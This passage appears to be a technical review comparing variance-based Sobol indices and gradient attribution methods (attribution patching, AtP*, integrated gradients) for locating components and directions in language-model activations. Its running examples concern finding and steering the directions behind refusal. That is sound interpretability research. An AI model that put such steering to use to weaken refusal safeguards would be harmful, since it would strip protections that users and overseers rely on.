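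- Each entry of the input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others.
- The function $h$ is a polynomial, and neither its degree nor the number of directions $r$ grows with $d$.
- The kernel depends only on the inner product of two inputs and satisfies some smoothness and positivity conditions.
- The number of samples is $n = d^{\,p+\delta}$ for a whole number $p$ and some $\delta$ between 0 and 1.
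- The part of $h$ with degree at most $p$ already depends on all $r$ directions.
- No single coordinate carries too much of the central subspace.

With $d^{\,p+\delta}$ samples, kernel ridge regression learns essentially only the part of the function with degree up to $p$. Zhu and colleagues first show that the gradient matrix of the fitted predictor is close to the true gradient matrix of this low-degree part. They then use a standard theorem on eigenvectors to bound the error in the subspace by the distance between the two matrices, divided by the smallest eigenvalue that belongs to a relevant direction.

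The predictor can therefore find the subspace before it predicts well. One test function adds a term of degree four to a linear term along the same direction. Because the linear term reveals the direction, slightly more than $d$ samples are enough to find it, while accurate prediction by the same method takes on the order of $d^4$. For $d = 100$, that means hundreds or thousands of samples to find the direction and 100 million to predict accurately. The function $(a \cdot x)^2/2$ has no linear part, so the theorem requires more than $d^2$ samples.

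Zhu and colleagues also analyze the first update of $M$. Their version adds a small multiple of the identity so that no direction loses all its weight. They prove that the update stretches every relevant direction and leaves the others nearly unchanged, which explains why a second round should do better, although they only conjecture how much better. In simulations with 100 dimensions and five rounds, the angle to the true subspace became small while the prediction error was still fairly large, and further rounds reduced both. The simulations included normally distributed inputs and subspaces concentrated on a few coordinates, two cases the theorem does not cover.

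Language-model activations are further from the theorem's conditions. Their entries are correlated and continuous, while the theorem assumes independent inputs, which rules out a direction that matters but never varies. The Laplace kernel that Beaglehole and colleagues use also fails the smoothness condition because its slope jumps where two inputs coincide, though the simulations included it. The number of samples is a larger obstacle. Beaglehole and colleagues report using as few as 64 labelled prompts, and Winninger expects to have roughly 1,000 activations with about 5,000 entries each. With fewer samples than dimensions, $p$ is zero. The degree-zero part of a polynomial is a constant, whose gradient reveals no direction, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. RFM may still work at that scale, perhaps because activations occupy far fewer dimensions than they have entries, but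 the evidence has to come from experiments on the models.

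## The case for variance-based indices

A direction can have a large gradient and still account for little of the variation in a model's score. Variance-based indices, also called Sobol indices, measure each input's share of that variation directly.

### Splitting the variance

Let $f$ be the score and let $x_1, \dots, x_d$ be independent inputs. The decomposition behind the indices writes $f$ as a constant, plus functions of single inputs, plus functions of pairs, and so on:

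$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{1\dots d}(x_1, \dots, x_d).$$

The constant $f_0$ is the mean score. The term $f_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i] - f_0$ is the amount by which the average score moves away from the mean when we fix $x_i$ and let everything else vary. The pair term $f_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i, x_j] - f_i - f_j - f_0$ is what remains when we fix both inputs and subtract their separate effects. Apart from the constant, each term averages to zero over any one of its inputs. Any two terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of $f$:

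$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(f_i) + \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Var}(f_{ij}) + \dots + \mathrm{Var}(f_{1\dots d}).$$

A Sobol index is a share of this sum. The first-order index $S_i$ counts only the term for $x_i$ alone, and the total index $S_i^T$ counts every term that involves $x_i$. With $x_{\sim i}$ standing for all the inputs except $x_i$,

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

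The total index is the fraction of the variance that remains, on average, when we know every input except $x_i$. Both indices lie between 0 and 1, and the total is never smaller than the first-order index. The gap between them is the part of the input's effect that depends on other inputs.

The function $f = x_1 + x_2 x_3$, with independent standard normal inputs, has variance 2. $x_1$ contributes half of the variance, so its first-order and total indices are both 1/2. The first-order index of $x_2$ is zero, because $x_2x_3$ averages to zero over $x_3$ for every value of $x_2$, but its total index is 1/2. $x_3$ has the same indices as $x_2$. If a model refused only when a prompt both concerned a dangerous topic and asked for practical help, its refusal score would contain this kind of interaction.

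The gradient matrix $C$ from the previous section does not distinguish interactions from additive effects. It is the identity matrix for both $x_1 + x_2x_3$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$, although the second function has no interactions. The Sobol indices of the two functions differ. For the second function, each input has a first-order index and a total index of 1/3.

### Jansen's estimator

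Computing a total index from its definition requires estimating a separate variance for each setting of the other inputs. Jansen's estimator avoids this by using the fact that the average squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice its variance.

1. Draw $M$ samples of all the inputs and store them as the rows of a table $A$. Draw $M$ more and store them in a table $B$.
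2. For input $i$, make a copy of $A$ and replace its $i$-th column with the $i$-th column of $B$. Call the result $A^{(i)}$.
3. Compute the score for every row of $A$ and every row of $A^{(i)}$.
4. Average the squared differences between matching rows, and divide by twice the estimated variance $\hat V$ of the score:

$$\hat S_i^T = \frac{1}{2M\hat V} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \Big( f(A_j) - f\big(A_j^{(i)}\big) \Big)^2 .$$

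For $f = x_1 + x_2x_3$, suppose a row of $A$ is $(1, 2, -1)$ and the matching row of $B$ is $(0, 1, 3)$. The row of $A$ has a score of −1. Replacing its second entry with the one from $B$ gives $(1, 1, -1)$, which has a score of 0, so this row contributes a squared difference of 1. Over many rows the average approaches 2, and dividing by twice the variance of $f$ gives the correct index, 1/2.

The first-order index uses the same runs plus the scores for $B$. A row of $B$ and the matching row of $A^{(i)}$ share only $x_i$, so half the average squared difference between their scores estimates the variance that $x_i$ alone leaves unexplained. Dividing this by $\hat V$ and subtracting the result from 1 gives $\hat S_i$.

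An "input" can also be a group of coordinates that the analyst replaces together. Grouping matters for language models because each input needs its own set of model runs, so fewer inputs mean fewer runs ("What a stable estimate costs" gives the counts).

### Large changes and scores without derivatives

The estimator needs only values of $f$, so $f$ can be a judge's rating or any other score without a usable derivative. The estimator also replaces inputs with values from across their whole range, so it directly measures the effects of large changes, like those steering usually makes to activations.

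Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, used these properties to explain the decisions of image classifiers. They laid an 11-by-11 grid over a picture and treated the strength of a mask over each cell as an input. To test the resulting ranking, they removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. On four networks, the total indices beat the other methods that use only a network's outputs and came close to the best gradient-based method. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) instead fits a polynomial to the classifier and calculates the indices from the polynomial's coefficients.

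The total index did less well on text. Fel and colleagues ranked the words of film reviews by their effect on BERT, an older language model they had trained to classify sentiment. On a deletion test where lower is better, the total index scored 0.662, while simply removing one word at a time scored 0.531. They traced the gap to their random masks, which removed half the words on average, often destroying the evidence for the classification. With masks that removed far fewer words, the total index improved to 0.527. A Sobol index depends on the distribution of changes used to compute it, and here that distribution affected the score more than the choice of method did.

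### A bound from the mean squared slope

Slopes do limit total indices from above. Let $\nu_i = \mathbb{E}[(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2]$ be the mean squared slope along input $i$, which is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $C$. For independent inputs,

$$S_i^T \le \frac{\kappa_i\,\nu_i}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

where the Poincaré constant $\kappa_i$ depends only on the distribution of $x_i$. It is $\sigma^2$ for a normal input with variance $\sigma^2$, and $(b-a)^2/\pi^2$ for an input spread uniformly between $a$ and $b$. Sobol and Kucherenko proved the bound for these two distributions, and Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended it to a much wider class.

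*Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) gives a short proof of an upper bound on the total index. Fixing every input except $x_i$ leaves a function of one variable. By Poincaré's inequality, the variance of that function is at most $\kappa_i$ times its mean squared slope. Averaging over the other inputs turns the variance into the numerator of the total index and the mean squared slope into $\nu_i$. Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ then shows that the total index is at most $\kappa_i \nu_i / \mathrm{Var}(f)$. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ with standard normal inputs, this bound is 1/2 for each input, which equals the total index.

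For inputs between −1 and 1, the constant in the bound is $4/\pi^2$, or about 0.405. Constantine and Diaz print $1/(4\pi^2)$, which is 16 times smaller and must be a slip. For $f = x_1$, their value would put the total index of $x_1$ below 0.08, but the true index is 1.

The bound makes gradients useful for screening. If the mean squared slope along an input is small enough, the analyst can discard the input without estimating its Sobol index. A large mean squared slope does not show that the input matters, because the bound gives only an upper limit on the index.

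Even the screening can fail if the distribution has a gap. Roustant and colleagues consider an input that is uniform on the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and a function that equals 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second. The slope is zero wherever the input can fall, yet the function has a variance of 1/4, so no finite multiple of the mean squared slope can bound the variance. Activations may be distributed somewhat like this along a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. If they form two clusters with little in between, and the refusal score levels off within each, the gradients at the prompts will be small even though moving from one cluster to the other changes the behavior.

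### Two functions on which slopes and variances disagree

The two kinds of measure mostly agree on well-behaved engineering functions. Constantine and Diaz compared them on a formula for the cycle time of a piston with seven parameters. The piston's surface area and the initial gas volume had the largest total indices, 0.60 and 0.35. They also had the largest mean squared slopes and the largest entries in the leading eigenvector of $C$. The rankings from the eigenvector and the total indices differed only in the order of the third and fourth parameters.

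It is easy to construct functions on which they disagree, though. One is a milder version of the previous section's function with tiny, steep ripples:

$$f = x_1 + 0.1\sin(50\,x_2),$$

with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1. The mean squared slope is 1 along $x_1$ and about 12.4 along $x_2$, so $C$ again favors $x_2$. But the variance of $x_1$ is 1/3 and the variance of the sine term is about 0.005, so $x_2$ carries only about 1.5% of the total. The derivative bound does not help, since it limits the index of $x_2$ to about 15, on a scale that ends at 1. Someone who steered along $x_2$ could never change the score by more than 0.2, however far they moved, while $x_1$ can change it by 2.

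The second disagreement has nothing to do with roughness. Let

$$f = 3x_1 + x_2,$$

where $x_1$ has a variance of 0.01 and $x_2$ has a variance of 4. This is the invented refusal score $3a + b$ from the first section, with numbers for how much each coordinate varies. As before, the gradient favors $x_1$. The variance of $f$ is $9 \times 0.01 + 4 = 4.09$, and $x_2$ carries about 98% of it.

As before, $x_1$ suits steering, and $x_2$ explains why ordinary prompts differ in score. But a step of length 1 is ten standard deviations of $x_1$ and only half a standard deviation of $x_2$, so the model may not work normally after such a step along $x_1$.

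### Weighting C by the covariance

A change to $C$ removes the second disagreement, and its derivation shows how the two methods are related. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two independent draws of the activation, let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix, and let $g = \nabla f(x)$. To first order, $f(x') - f(x) \approx g^{\top}(x' - x)$. Squaring, halving and averaging gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x') - f(x))^2\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g^{\top}(x'-x)(x'-x)^{\top} g\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[g^{\top}\Sigma\, g\big] = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma^{1/2}\, C\, \Sigma^{1/2}\big).$$

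The left-hand side is exactly $\mathrm{Var}(f)$. The second approximation replaces the product of differences with its average, $2\Sigma$, which is accurate if the gradient is nearly constant or at least unrelated to where $x$ lies. The matrix $\Sigma^{1/2} C\, \Sigma^{1/2}$ is the covariance-weighted version of $C$, and its eigenvalues sum to the approximate variance of the score. Multiplying its eigenvectors by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ gives the solutions of $Cv = \mu\Sigma^{-1}v$, the equation that Zahm and colleagues proposed for normally distributed inputs. Their correction therefore finds, to first order, the directions that explain the most variance.

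For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, the ordinary and the weighted matrices are

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{1/2} C\, \Sigma^{1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The only nonzero eigenvalue of the weighted matrix is 4.09, the variance of $f$. Dividing the diagonal entries by 4.09 gives the Sobol indices, 0.02 and 0.98.

The same argument works for part of an activation. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, derive the index of one transformer component as approximately $\mathbb{E}[g^{\top}\Sigma\,g]/\mathrm{Var}(f)$, where $g$ and $\Sigma$ refer to that component's output alone. For a single direction $v$ of length one, suppose we replace only the part of the activation that lies along $v$ with a value from another draw. The index is then roughly

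$$\frac{(v^{\top} C\, v)\,(v^{\top}\Sigma\, v)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

which is the mean squared slope along $v$ times the variance along $v$, as a share of the variance of the score. A direction that never varies scores zero because of the second factor, and a direction that later layers do not use scores zero because of the first.

The weighting does not help with $x_1 + 0.1\sin(50x_2)$. Both inputs have a variance of 1/3, so the weighted matrix still ranks $x_2$ first, with a value of about 4.1 against 0.33 for $x_1$, although $x_2$ contributes only 0.005 to the output variance. A straight-line approximation fails when the input changes by more than the length of one oscillation, and the only remedy is to change the input by the full amount and run the model.

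### Correlated activations

The decomposition assumes independent inputs, but the entries of an activation are not independent. To see how much this matters, consider $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both inputs are normal with variance 1. The table gives the indices of $x_1$ for three values of the correlation between the inputs. The last column gives the value that Jansen's estimator approaches when we draw each row from the correlated distribution and then replace $x_1$ with a value from an unrelated row.

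| Correlation | First-order index | Total index | Jansen's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5.00 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the first-order index is larger than the total index, which cannot happen with independent inputs. If we know $x_1$, we know nearly everything about $f$, but the same is true of $x_2$, so $x_1$ adds little once we know $x_2$. The estimator matches neither index, because the replacement creates pairs of values that rarely occur together. In a language model, such pairs correspond to off-manifold activations, which no ordinary prompt would produce. With a correlation of −0.9, the two inputs normally almost cancel. The replacement destroys the cancellation, and the estimated share of the variance is 5, although a share cannot exceed 1.

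Fel and colleagues did not face this problem because they drew the mask values independently. Researchers cannot do this with activations that come from prompts, and there are three common ways to respond to the problem.

One way to handle correlated coordinates is to group them and replace each group as a whole, which also reduces the number of inputs. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) computed Sobol indices for a network with eight inputs but judged the method practically impossible for larger convolutional networks, and used a local method for the image classifier VGG-16. Fel and colleagues had already applied the indices to a version of VGG-16 by grouping pixels into grid cells. For a transformer, the natural groups are whole attention or MLP outputs. Correlations within a group then cause no problem, but correlations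 between groups remain, since each layer computes its output from the outputs of earlier layers.

Another reply is to use Shapley effects, which borrow a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Let $V(T)$ be the share of the variance that the inputs in a set $T$ explain together, $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_T])/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. The effect of input $i$ is the average amount by which it raises this share, taken over every order in which one could add the inputs:

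$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{|T|}}\,\Big[V\big(T \cup \{i\}\big) - V(T)\Big].$$

The effects are never negative and always add up to 1, with or without correlations. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ adds 0.95 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its effect is the average, 0.5. The same is true of $x_2$. The drawback is that 24 groups form more than 16 million sets, and each set requires an average over activations with some groups held fixed.

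Shapley effects have a worse defect for finding directions that control behavior, because they can be large for an input that has no influence on the output. Let $f = x_1$, and let $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Then $x_2$ alone explains 81% of the variance of $f$, so its Shapley effect is about 0.4, even though changing $x_2$ would not change $f$. This may be acceptable for monitoring but not for steering.

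*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore et al., 2025) addresses this by adding a causal graph of the inputs. It models each input as a function of its causes and an independent noise term, then divides the variance among the noise terms. One version averages only over orders in which causes come before effects, which also reduces the computation. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and $f = x_1$, then $x_2$ is assigned none of the variance. The layers of a transformer have a known order, but each component computes its output deterministically from earlier activations, so it is unclear what its noise term would be.

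The remaining reply is to keep Jansen's formula but choose replacement values that fit the rest of the activation. The analyst takes each new value from a similar prompt rather than an unrelated one, hoping that the altered activation still resembles one the model would produce.

### The Interchange-Group Sobol study

In June 2026, Guo and colleagues tried matched replacements on two small language models. Most of their results concern GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. They divided it into 24 groups, one for the attention output and one for the MLP output of each layer, and intervened only at the last token before the answer. The score $Y$ was the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. They used three tasks:

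- factual recall, such as completing "Yahoo! Tech is owned by";
- indirect object identification, where the model has to work out which of two named people a sentence should end with;
- induction, where it has to continue a repeated sequence.

For each task they formed 500 pairs of prompts. The second prompt in a pair, the donor, was one of the ten nearest neighbors of the first in a space that combined the score with the size of each layer's direct contribution to it. For each group $g$, they ran the first prompt twice more, once with the group's output replaced by the donor's and once with it set to zero. This gave two indices on the same scale:

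$$ST_{\mathrm{swap}}(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\mathrm{swap},g})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad ST_{\mathrm{zero}}(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\mathrm{zero},g})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The swap index is Jansen's formula with matched donors. The zero index uses the same scale but is not a share of variance, because zero is not a draw from the distribution of activations. If swapping does more damage than zeroing, Guo and colleagues conclude that the group carries information specific to the prompt. If zeroing does more damage, they conclude that later layers depend more on the presence of the group's output than on its content.

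On factual recall, the first MLP layer had the largest swap index, 0.181, which was 2.31 times its zero index. The next group, the attention output of the tenth layer, had 0.044. Three standard methods ranked the first MLP layer much lower among the 24 groups: 9th by zero ablation, 11th by direct contribution to the logits, and 13th by AtP*, a gradient-based estimate of patching effects. In the Yahoo example, replacing this layer's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer from 1st to 95th among the model's predictions.

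The squared formula, as well as the swaps, contributes to the new ranking. When Guo and colleagues replaced each group's output with its average over prompts and applied the same formula, the first MLP again ranked highest, at 0.103. Their zero-ablation ranking instead used the mean drop in the score, where increases on some prompts cancel decreases on others, just as slopes can cancel in an average gradient.

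Matching donors by similarity made little difference. As Guo and colleagues varied how close a donor had to be, the swap index of the first MLP stayed between 0.12 and 0.19 with no clear trend, and random donors gave 0.167. So the ranking does not depend on the matching rule, but the experiment also provides no evidence that matching solves the problem of correlated activations. Using Gaussian noise in place of a donor's activation still gave 0.101, so more than half of the index could reflect a general disturbance unrelated to the content of the donor prompt.

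Controlling how donors differ from the recipient does give evidence about content. When donor and recipient differed in both the subject and the relation (such as "is a citizen of"), the swap index of the first MLP was 0.214. It fell to 0.081 when they shared the relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared the subject. For the attention output of the tenth layer, sharing the subject had the larger effect, reducing the index from 0.067 to 0.014. Noise cannot explain this pattern. An analyst studying refusal could similarly vary the topic and harmfulness of donor prompts separately.

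**The error bound.** Guo and colleagues also bound the distance between their swap index and an ideal Sobol index $ST^{\star}$, for groups that vary independently:

$$\big|ST_{\mathrm{swap}} - ST^{\star}\big| \le \frac{16B\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{int}} + 3\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dep}}}{v_0}.$$

Here $B$ is the score's largest possible magnitude, and $v_0$ is a lower bound on its variance in the ideal case. The error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{int}}$ measures how far the actual swap departs from a clean replacement of the group, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dep}}$ measures how much dependence between groups changes the variance and the squared differences. Closer matching reduces $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{int}}$ but not $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dep}}$.

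The bound is too loose to certify a result. With scores of up to 10, a variance of 5 and no dependence, a typical error of 0.05 in the score gives a bound of 1.6, though the index only runs from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues checked the bound in a simulation with two groups, where they could calculate both errors, and it held in all 16 settings that met its conditions.

An ideal index cannot exceed 1, so they treat any estimate above 1 as a sign that the intervention has pushed the model off-manifold, and they exclude that group. This happened for 3 of the 72 combinations of group and task, all of them in the first layer and none on factual recall. In one induction example, swapping the first MLP's output moved the correct word from 1st to 3,408th place. The test catches only failures that push the estimate above 1. In the table above, breaking a correlation of −0.9 gives an estimate of 5, but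 breaking a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.26, which looks normal.

**Stability.** Guo and colleagues repeated the factual-recall analysis with three random seeds for GPT-2 small. The first MLP had the largest index each time, within 8% of 0.181 and three to four times the second largest. They describe the top three as identical across seeds in the main text, but report in the appendix that second and third place changed. The ranking depends on the task and the model. On indirect object identification, late attention layers had the largest indices, and zeroing the first MLP did more damage than swapping it. On factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model, the first attention layer had the largest swap index, and zeroing that layer did far more damage than swapping it.

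Finally, a masking test kept only the highest-ranked groups, set the others to zero at the answer position, and measured how well GPT-2 small still recalled facts. The unmasked model was right 91.2% of the time. Each cell below gives the accuracy, followed by the share of the original logit difference that remained.

| Groups kept | Ranked by swap index | Ranked by zero ablation | Chosen at random |
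|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0%, 78.5% | 57.4%, 26.4% | 59.5%, 26.7% |
| 4 | 75.4%, 50.2% | 78.0%, 44.9% | 63.1%, 35.6% |
| 8 | 81.6%, 76.4% | 81.4%, 63.6% | 67.7%, 40.0% |

With two groups, the swap ranking is 12.6 points more accurate than the zero-ablation ranking (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 18.6). With four, the zero-ablation ranking is slightly more accurate. With eight, the accuracies are almost equal, but the swap ranking preserves more of the logit difference. The swap ranking preserves less of that difference with four groups than with two. The test is rough because adding a group can evidently make the result worse when the groups it normally works with are still missing.

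The study ranks whole components on factual recall and two similar tasks with one-word answers, so it does not test directions or safety outputs. Applying the method to refusal would require replacing only the part of an activation that lies in a candidate subspace, and using a refusal margin as the score. The matching rule would also need to change, because it pairs prompts with similar scores and would mostly give refused prompts other refused prompts as donors. The swap would leave the refusal signal almost unchanged, so a direction that controls refusal could receive an index near zero.

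## The case for gradient attribution

Computing a Sobol index requires new model runs for every group of inputs, and Guo and colleagues examined only 24 groups. Gradient attribution scores every component at every token position after three passes through the model. Each attribution score is specific to one prompt and has a sign, so it predicts whether changing that component would raise or lower the output score, and by how much.

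### The first-order estimate

Activation patching replaces a component's activation $h$ with its activation on a donor prompt and measures the change in the output score $f$. If $\delta$ is the donor activation minus the original, the change is $\Delta = f(h + \delta) - f(h)$. Each component at each position requires a separate run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

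Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut. A Taylor expansion of the patched score gives

$$f(h + \delta) = f(h) + \delta^{\top}\nabla f(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term, $\hat\Delta = \delta^{\top}\nabla f(h)$. One forward pass on each prompt supplies $\delta$ for all components, and one backward pass on the original prompt supplies all the gradients. After that, each score takes a single line of code, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) prints. For the 1,200 attention heads of GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold saving over patching each head at each position.

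Suppose a component's activation is $(2, 0)$ on a harmful request and $(1, 3)$ on a harmless donor, and the gradient of the refusal margin is $(0.5, -1)$. Then $\delta = (-1, 3)$ and the score is $-0.5 - 3 = -3.5$. The method predicts that the swap would lower the refusal margin by 3.5.

Because the estimate is linear, the score of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' scores. Likewise, the score of an activation is the sum of its scores along any set of perpendicular directions that span the space, where a direction $v$ of length one has score $(v^{\top}\delta)(v^{\top}\nabla f)$. In the invented example where the refusal score is $3a + b$, only $b$ gets a sizable attribution score, so attribution patching identifies the same coordinate as a variance-based index, with far fewer runs.

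The linear estimate is most accurate for small changes. When Nanda tested it on GPT-2 small, it was accurate for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. One reason is that layer normalization rescales the residual stream before each step, so a patch's effect depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. This may help explain why AtP*, Kramár and colleagues' improved version of the estimate, ranked the first MLP layer 13th on factual recall, while the swap index ranked it first.

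Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses. The analyst then actually patches the highest-scoring components, which takes one run each and exposes any false positives. Components that wrongly score near zero are a bigger problem because nobody checks them.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use a function of one variable to show how a gradient can wrongly give a component a score of zero. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. Replacing $x = 2$ with a donor value of 0 lowers $f$ by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the first-order estimate is zero. Patching from 0 to 2 instead gives an estimate of 2, twice the true change, because the slope at 0 is 1 and the step is 2.

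Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line between the two points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\big(h + t\,\delta\big)\,dt .$$

In the example, the slope is 0 on half the line and 1 on the other half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying it by the step of −2 gives −1, the true change. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores of all coordinates always sum to the exact change in $f$, a property called completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

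Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ and a move from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients assign the whole change to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input along the whole line. A Shapley-style average over the order in which the inputs change gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. They also argued that a few axioms single out integrated gradients, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and gives characterizations with other sets of axioms.

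Inside a transformer, the analyst also has to choose the path. Moving one component at a time gives its exact patching effect, given enough steps, but requires a separate series of passes for each component. EAP-IG, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), instead blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions and averages the gradients of all components over these blends. This takes only a few passes in total, but all the components move together along the path, so a component's score may differ from the effect of patching it alone.

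Accuracy also depends on where the gradients are taken. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which applies EAP-IG to the steering of refusal, takes them at the midpoint of each step, so the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tests gradients taken halfway between the original and donor activations and finds that they closely track the effect of replacing the whole activation. If every pair of prompts appears in both directions, the leading error of this midpoint method is half that of ordinary attribution patching and has the opposite sign.

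### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* to catch two kinds of components that gradient attribution misses. It misses the first kind because attention saturates. Attention weights are a softmax of scores, and each score is the product of a query vector and a key vector. When only one score varies, the softmax reduces to an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. Suppose a score of 8 gives a weight of 0.9997, and the donor would lower the score to −2 and the weight to 0.12. The slope at 8 is about 0.0003, so the linear estimate of the change in weight is −0.003, but the true change is −0.88. AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

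The second kind comes from cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. A 10% error in the indirect effect changes it to −4.95 and the total to 0.05, a tenth of the true value. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer so that it cannot contribute to the cancellation, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

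"AtP*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" (2024) tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives, which included patching random subsets of components, and AtP* did better still. Most of the gain for attention came from computing the softmax exactly. The layer-by-layer correction for cancellation mattered less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. The paper recommends plain attribution patching for MLP neurons over many prompts. The test covered only rankings, so it provides little evidence about whether the estimated effects are the right size.

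### What has replaced AtP*

Several later methods change the rules of backpropagation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats attention weights and normalization factors as constants during the backward pass, without extra computation. On indirect object identification, the two-name task from the previous section, its results for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with those of real patching, compared with 0.006 for plain attribution patching.

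Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, started from a problem that patching shares with gradients. Suppose two positions each have an attention weight of 0.5 and carry the same value, 1, while a third has no weight and the value 0. If we remove one of the first two, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Only removing both changes it. With $s_j$ for the attention weights and $g_j$ for the slope of the output with respect to each weight, the slope with respect to attention score $j$ is

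$$s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k),$$

which vanishes when all the positions with real weight contribute equally. Their method, GIM, flattens the softmax during the backward pass to approximate the effect of removing several positions together. It also halves gradients through products. If $x = 3$ feeds a query $4x$ and a key $5x$, their product is 180, and setting $x$ to zero removes 180, but the first-order estimate is 360.

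*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error in attribution patching to the second-order term, $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$. The curvature in this term comes mainly from the layers after the patched component. In three model families, it was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Zhang and Wang conclude that repairs to single operations, including those in AtP* and GIM, cannot remove most of the error, though their comparison leaves out AtP*. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step correction recomputes the gradient and the second-order term at five points along the path.

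| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
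| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |

GIM does badly here partly because it is designed to predict the effects of joint removals, while the table measures the effects of single patches. The factual recall results are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang ran integrated gradients separately for each head, so the error should approach zero as the number of steps grows, yet it is still about 40% with ten steps. Either the score changes very unevenly along the path, or the estimate and the measurement are for slightly different changes.

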